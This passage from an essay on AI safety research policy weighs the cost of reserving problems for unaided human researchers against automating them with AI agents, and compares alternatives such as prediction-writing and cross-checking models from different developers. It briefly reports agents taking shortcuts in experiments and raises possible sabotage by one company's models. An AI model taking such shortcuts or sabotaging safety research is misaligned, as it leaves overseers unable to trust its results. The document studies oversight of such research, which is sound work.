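$$\frac{m-[f+(1-f)m]}{m}=f\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

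| Share of time unaided | AI doubles output | AI multiplies output by 10 | AI multiplies output by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (one person in a team of 20) | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 20% (one day a week) | 10% | 18% | 19.8% |

The share of output lost never exceeds the share of time that the team reserves, however productive AI becomes. If AI multiplies output by ten, a team that reserves 5 per cent of its time would need about 17 extra days to finish what it could have done in a year without the reserve.

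The percentage doesn't show how much work that is. Two researchers who spend six weeks on a reserved problem do 12 person-weeks of unaided work. With AI, they could have done the equivalent of 24 person-weeks if it doubles their output, or 120 if it multiplies it by ten.

The formula also uses one value of $m$ for all kinds of work. But $m$ may be very large for reducing a well-measured failure and close to 1 for deciding whether a research direction is hopeless, in which case researchers would lose almost nothing by working unaided.

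Another simplification is to treat all output as equally valuable. In the earlier example of ten AI studies with a possible shared flaw, most of the studies after the third added very little evidence, so a laboratory could skip a few. But a problem reserved for evidence needs very capable people, whose time may be worth far more than average if they are the ones who notice when agents go wrong.

Finally, agents don't always need someone watching them. Chen and colleagues' agents could work by themselves for two days, during which their supervisors could have done something else. For work like that, the loss might be well below the figures in the table.

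### When the reserved problem is urgent

The formula's most serious omission is delay. Suppose a question would take two people six weeks by hand, or three working days with AI. If the laboratory reserves it and nobody can continue without the answer, the project finishes 27 working days later, even if the team reserved only 5 per cent of its time. If the question is about a danger in a model that people already use, they remain exposed to it during the delay.

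A laboratory can reduce this risk by having agents work on the same question while the human team works unaided. Someone outside the team could read the agents' answer after three days. If the agents reported a danger, the laboratory could act immediately. If they reported none, it could wait for the human answer before doing anything it couldn't undo. This would weaken the comparison a little, because the two researchers might infer from an emergency response what the agents had found.

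Waiting for the human answer does less harm if the laboratory also holds back its next model until that answer arrives. The laboratory may lose money or its lead over competitors, but its models don't get further ahead of its safety research. If it keeps building more capable models in the meantime, the delay worsens the problem Carlsmith worries about.

Problems reserved for practice needn't cause any delay, because a laboratory can choose ones that nobody is waiting for.

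### Cheaper ways to get some of the same benefits

A laboratory could also try to get the benefits it wants from a reserve by other methods. Nobody seems to have compared these methods directly with a reserve, so the table gives judgements based on the evidence on each.

| Method | Skill it preserves | Independent evidence it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with AI as a tutor | Much of it, if people still do the work | Almost none | Practice at getting unstuck alone |
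| Predicting a result before seeing the AI's | Judgement about results | A little | Practice at building experiments, and any new observations |
| Checking with another developer's models | Almost none | Some, quickly | Protection from errors that most models share |
| Formal proof | None, unless people study the proof | Very strong evidence for the exact statement | Any assurance that the statement is the right one |

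**Learning with AI as a tutor.** A newcomer could write the code for a lie detector, run the experiment and interpret the result themselves, but ask an AI system to explain anything they don't understand. This should save time, because one good answer can clear up a confusion that might otherwise take days to resolve. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help and don't object to someone learning an unfamiliar method that way, though they don't offer it as a replacement for newcomers' unaided practice.

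The Trio trial weakly suggested that tutoring by an AI system protects skill, but people may find it hard to stop at an explanation when they could get a complete solution by asking one more question. Tutoring doesn't help the evidence rationale, because the AI system's ideas can enter the work from the start.

Before opening an agent's results, a researcher can write down what they expect and why. Chen and colleagues' system would make this easy because its agents had to describe each method in a short paper before anyone knew its score, and couldn't change the paper afterwards. A researcher could read one, predict how well the method would do on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, then check the score. At 15 minutes each, 100 predictions would take 25 hours, compared with 480 hours for two people working on a reserved problem for six weeks.

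Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors to make predictions before the experiments. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts, and the agents did. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed nearly all of their errors. People can learn a lot from a specific prediction that turns out to be wrong.

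A researcher's prediction is weak evidence, though. If the researcher expected a detector to catch 70 per cent of lies and the agents report 95 per cent, someone should investigate. If the researcher also expected 95 per cent, the laboratory has learned little from the match, because nobody has tested the model again.

**Checking work with models from different developers** keeps most of the speed of automation and might catch mistakes or sabotage specific to one company's models. It would have been a sensible addition to Chen and colleagues' study, where Claude checked code that Claude wrote. It wouldn't give people any practice at research.

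Models from different companies make many of the same errors on the tasks where researchers have compared them, and they may share poor research habits too. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it showed nearly all the same failures as Claude.

Even so, another developer's model could sometimes provide better evidence than people. In the earlier worked example, an unaided study with an even chance of sharing the AI studies' flaw reduced the risk from 2.4 to 1.7 per cent. If a study by another developer's model was as good as the original AI studies, it would match that reduction with about a 63 per cent chance of sharing the flaw, and exceed it with a lower chance. It could match the human study despite being more likely to share the flaw because it would be better at catching unsafe models when the flaw is absent.

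But someone still has to weigh conflicting answers. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts while the others were much harsher, and the agents gave too much weight to the lenient one.

**Formal proof.** If people can state a question exactly, a proof that passes a proof checker is better evidence than an unaided study. But many of the questions that matter most for safety are hard to state exactly. Carlsmith would automate research that people can check by proof or experiment, then use it to help automate the rest.

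A mathematician can also check every line of a proof and still not know why the result is true, as Heidari and Mohseni point out. They contrast this with the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in the 1970s using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that anyone understands. A newcomer could still learn a great deal by working out its main idea and explaining it to a colleague, but a laboratory would have to set aside time for that too.
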